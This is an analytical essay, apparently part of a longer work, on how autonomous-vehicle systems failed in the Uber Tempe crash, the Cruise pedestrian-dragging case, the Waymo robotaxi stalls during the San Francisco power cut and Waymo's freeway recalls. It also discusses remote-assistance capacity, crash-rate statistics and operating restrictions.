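On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car was travelling at 44 miles an hour when it detected her, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car tracked her until it hit her but never slowed down for her.

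The software predicted an object's path from the object's usual goal, such as a vehicle continuing along its lane, and from its past positions, or tracking history. The software assigned no set goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a person would cross, but only from their movement and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

The car's software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. It kept reclassifying her, and each time it discarded her tracking history.

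| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
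| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The pedestrian's successive positions would have shown that she was walking across the road. Uber's software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly it could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before the impact. At that moment, the software classified her as a cyclist riding along the next lane.

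The NTSB says that the software failed to classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path because there was no crosswalk and the design did not allow for jaywalking. The assumption that people cross at crosswalks was part of the design, whereas a model learns a shortcut from its training data, but both can fail in the same way. Most people cross at crosswalks, so the cue is usually right, but it is wrong about the people a driver least expects.

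A design assumption is easier to find and change than a shortcut a model has learned. Anyone reviewing Uber's design could have asked what the car would do about a person crossing outside a crosswalk, while DeGrave and colleagues had to edit X-rays to discover that their COVID-19 detectors used side markers. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's tracking history when the classification changed. But as with the asthma rule in the pneumonia project, a readable rule helps only if somebody notices that it is wrong.

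The classifier might also have learned to associate pedestrians with crosswalks, which could help explain why it never recognised this one. The crash alone cannot show whether it did, so researchers would have to test the classifier on the same person with and without a crosswalk and see whether its output changed.

Uber's experience on the road had given little warning. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. They had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the Uber car. Uber could learn a lot from that record about how its cars handled ordinary traffic, but very little about how they would respond to someone crossing a dark road with a bicycle.

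### The pause before braking

The software did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact, and it then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the pause, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, and the safety driver could take over. But the software did not alert the driver when the pause began.

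After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour. If the brakes had reached the maximum Uber allowed as soon as the software recognised the emergency, the impact speed would have been about 17 miles an hour. Real brakes take time to build up force, so in practice the impact speed would have been higher than that.

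The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies thought that the two systems' radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have worked, but a second, independent system could well have saved her.

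The safety driver was watching a television show on a phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and it rarely checked the videos that would have shown whether drivers were paying attention.

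The investigators expected a system under development to have limitations, and thought the danger these posed depended on the safeguards around them. This is close to the conditional view. Uber's car failed by that standard too, because the software delayed braking, the Volvo system was off and the driver was not watching.

### When pulling over is the wrong response

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Luu's notes on an outside law firm's report about the case, the Cruise car hit her and stopped, then started moving again with her stuck underneath and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

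Exponent, an engineering consultancy, investigated the technical causes. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that the firm found. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position. The car therefore drove on when it should have made an emergency stop.

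Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars that November. It told the regulator that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull the car out of traffic. The update was meant to keep a car still after a collision like this one.

Pulling over is often sensible, since a car that stops in a traffic lane can be hit from behind. But the car can do it safely only if it correctly detects what is around and underneath it. The taxiing aircraft could remain in its recovery set by keeping its brakes on. The Cruise car had also stopped, but it left that safe position because of faulty perception.

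So a car needs very little perception to stay stopped, but it can need a great deal to decide that it is safe to move again. A company could therefore require a car to stay still after any contact until a person has checked it. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 collisions leave someone under the car or touching it, and that the software misses one of those ten people. If cars pull over whenever they detect nobody, one will move with a person still there. Making every car wait would prevent this, but about 990 cars with nobody under or touching them would also stand in the road until someone had checked. That may be acceptable on a city street, but it would be dangerous on a motorway.

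The case also shows that regulators cannot judge whether a fallback works unless the operator discloses failures. Cruise reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

### Hundreds of cars and a citywide power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, designs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it can go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many asked for confirmation that a backlog formed, and some cars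 waited in the road.

This is selective prediction with a human fallback. It works well if cars need human help at different times, but a power cut makes many of them need it at once.

Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a more detailed account. For the first few hours, the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual number, and at about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and fell in the regulator's category for cars that cannot proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of those stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

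Some of these stops had other causes, such as traffic jams, so the total overstates the problem with dark traffic lights. The county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. It seems to have counted each stop as a separate car, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area. But its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals matches Waymo's percentages.

### Why a team that usually copes can fall behind

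In an invented example, five remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a car's request, so together they can answer ten a minute. On a normal day they get four requests a minute. If the cars ask independently, more than ten requests will arrive in only about one minute out of 350, and the team will soon catch up. A manager seeing these figures would think the team had plenty of spare capacity.

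Then the power fails and 100 cars request help at once. The workers answer five cars every 30 seconds, so the last five wait ten minutes, and 85 cars stand still for at least two minutes. Ordinary requests also keep coming, so the backlog shrinks by only six requests a minute and takes about 17 minutes to clear.

A lasting rise in requests is worse than a single burst. If the power cut keeps the flow at 12 requests a minute, the queue grows by two every minute for as long as the cut lasts. With a answers a minute and r requests a minute, a backlog of B clears in

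B / (a − r) minutes,

but only if a is greater than r. Adding one more worker would raise a to 12, which would just stop the queue from growing.

Waymo (2026) reports that in February it had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That ratio may be adequate on ordinary days, but it may not be during a power cut or an earthquake, when a large share of the cars in one city might need help within minutes.

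The waiting cars can also create more work. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford CIS, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. A remote worker who takes requests in order might tell a car to go while the car blocking it is still waiting. Somebody would need to see the whole jam and decide which car should move first.

The human fallback for emergencies failed at the same time. San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and responders once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. SFCTA says Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than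 a fault in the cars' software. That seems fair, though the cars' caution produced the requests.

### Fewer requests, or more people to answer them

Waymo has since added an alert that sounds when requests about dark lights suddenly increase. This is a simple kind of shift monitor.

Waymo can also now send its cars a message that an area has lost power. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), cars that get this message do not need to request help at dark lights. In the example above, that could cut 12 requests a minute back to four without new staff.

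But it shortens the queue by removing a check. That matters little if remote workers nearly always told the cars to go ahead, but if they often stopped a car from making a mistake, those mistakes will now happen at junctions where other drivers are also confused. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars usually manage, but some of those cars had first sent a request to a remote worker. The best evidence of how much the check mattered would be the share of requests in which the worker disagreed with the car's decision.

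California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that California rules approved in April 2026 require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. The rules also let officials order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. An operator can meet these limits during a power cut only if it has enough staff for the worst hour or can move its cars without a conversation about each one.

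### Crash rates compared with human drivers

These failures have to be weighed against evidence that Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers do. The company's latest figure is 95% fewer, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. An older company figure, in CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, was 91%.

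Waymo's published comparisons count crashes per mile driven without a person at the wheel, regardless of fault. They compare this rate with an estimate for human drivers in the same cities, based largely on police records. Police never hear about many minor collisions, so the human rate for those is uncertain. Serious crashes are much less likely to go unreported, so comparisons of them are more reliable.

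Critics object that Waymo chooses the comparison and does much of the analysis itself, and that the human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without modern safety features. These objections are reasonable, but the resulting bias would have to be very large to change the conclusion. Suppose human drivers are estimated to have 100 serious crashes over a distance in which Waymo's cars have five. If that estimate is twice as high as it should be, the true comparison is 50 to five, which is still a 90% reduction.

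With only five crashes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 11.7 crashes, so the reduction in this example could be anywhere from 88% to 98%. Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its rate was lower. Waymo's cars were driving four million miles a week in February 2026, and at that rate it would take more than a year.

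The comparison also has a selection problem, because Waymo keeps its cars off some roads and out of some conditions. If the human figures include driving in floods and Waymo's do not, part of the difference comes from avoiding floods. A passenger has no reason to mind, since a taxi that stays out of floods is safer. But Waymo's figure then reflects the combined effect of the cars, the limits on where and when they drive, and their remote workers, and it could get worse if Waymo relaxed those limits.

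This comparison is the best argument in the car cases for restricted operation. Like the MASAI trial of breast screening software, it measures the results of the whole arrangement in use. It is weaker than MASAI because no one assigned journeys at random to Waymo or human drivers. It also leaves out harm that involves no crash, such as the delayed ambulance, and its average mostly reflects ordinary driving.

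### Recalls that narrowed the operating conditions

Waymo owns all its cars, so it can change within hours where and when they drive. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit, detected the water and slowed down, but drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that Waymo responded the same day by restricting its cars when and where flooding was more likely on faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

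Waymo enforced this limit with weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. A car kept away from the water does not have to estimate its depth. Tesla's detector, by contrast, has to recognise fog through the same cameras that the fog is obscuring.

Construction zones on freeways have been harder to handle. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six occasions in April when Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given priority to avoiding other hazards.

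Waymo restricted freeway driving again and updated the software. The new version was better at recognising construction zones and slowed the car down when it detected a possible one. Freeway trips began to resume on 25 June.

The problem came back between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed lanes. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that the company updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

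The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the DMV's reason, "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, and was still working on a fix at the end of November. The company says none of the 11 incidents since October caused a collision or an injury.

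A ban on freeways rules out more road than necessary, because most stretches of freeway have no construction. But it can be enforced reliably with a map, whereas a ban on construction zones alone would depend on the software recognising cones, which it had failed to do.

Deciding when to lift a restriction is harder than imposing one. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA is examining whether the recall's software update failed, since most of the known violations happened after Waymo installed it.

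The autumn incidents give an idea of how long a trial would need to be. There were eight in 37 days, or about one every four and a half days. If they happened independently at that rate, a fleet with no fix would still have a 5% chance of going 14 days without one, so that would be only modest evidence that a fix had worked. To show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen to a tenth of what it was, Waymo would need about 139 days without an incident, with its cars driving as much on freeways as before.

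Even that is too optimistic, because the incidents are not independent. Seven cars went wrong on one day in May and three on one day in November. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same cone layout, so many days without an incident may only mean that the cars have not met a confusing one. Waymo could learn more, without putting road workers at risk, by testing the cars on a closed track with many different cone layouts before letting them back onto freeways.
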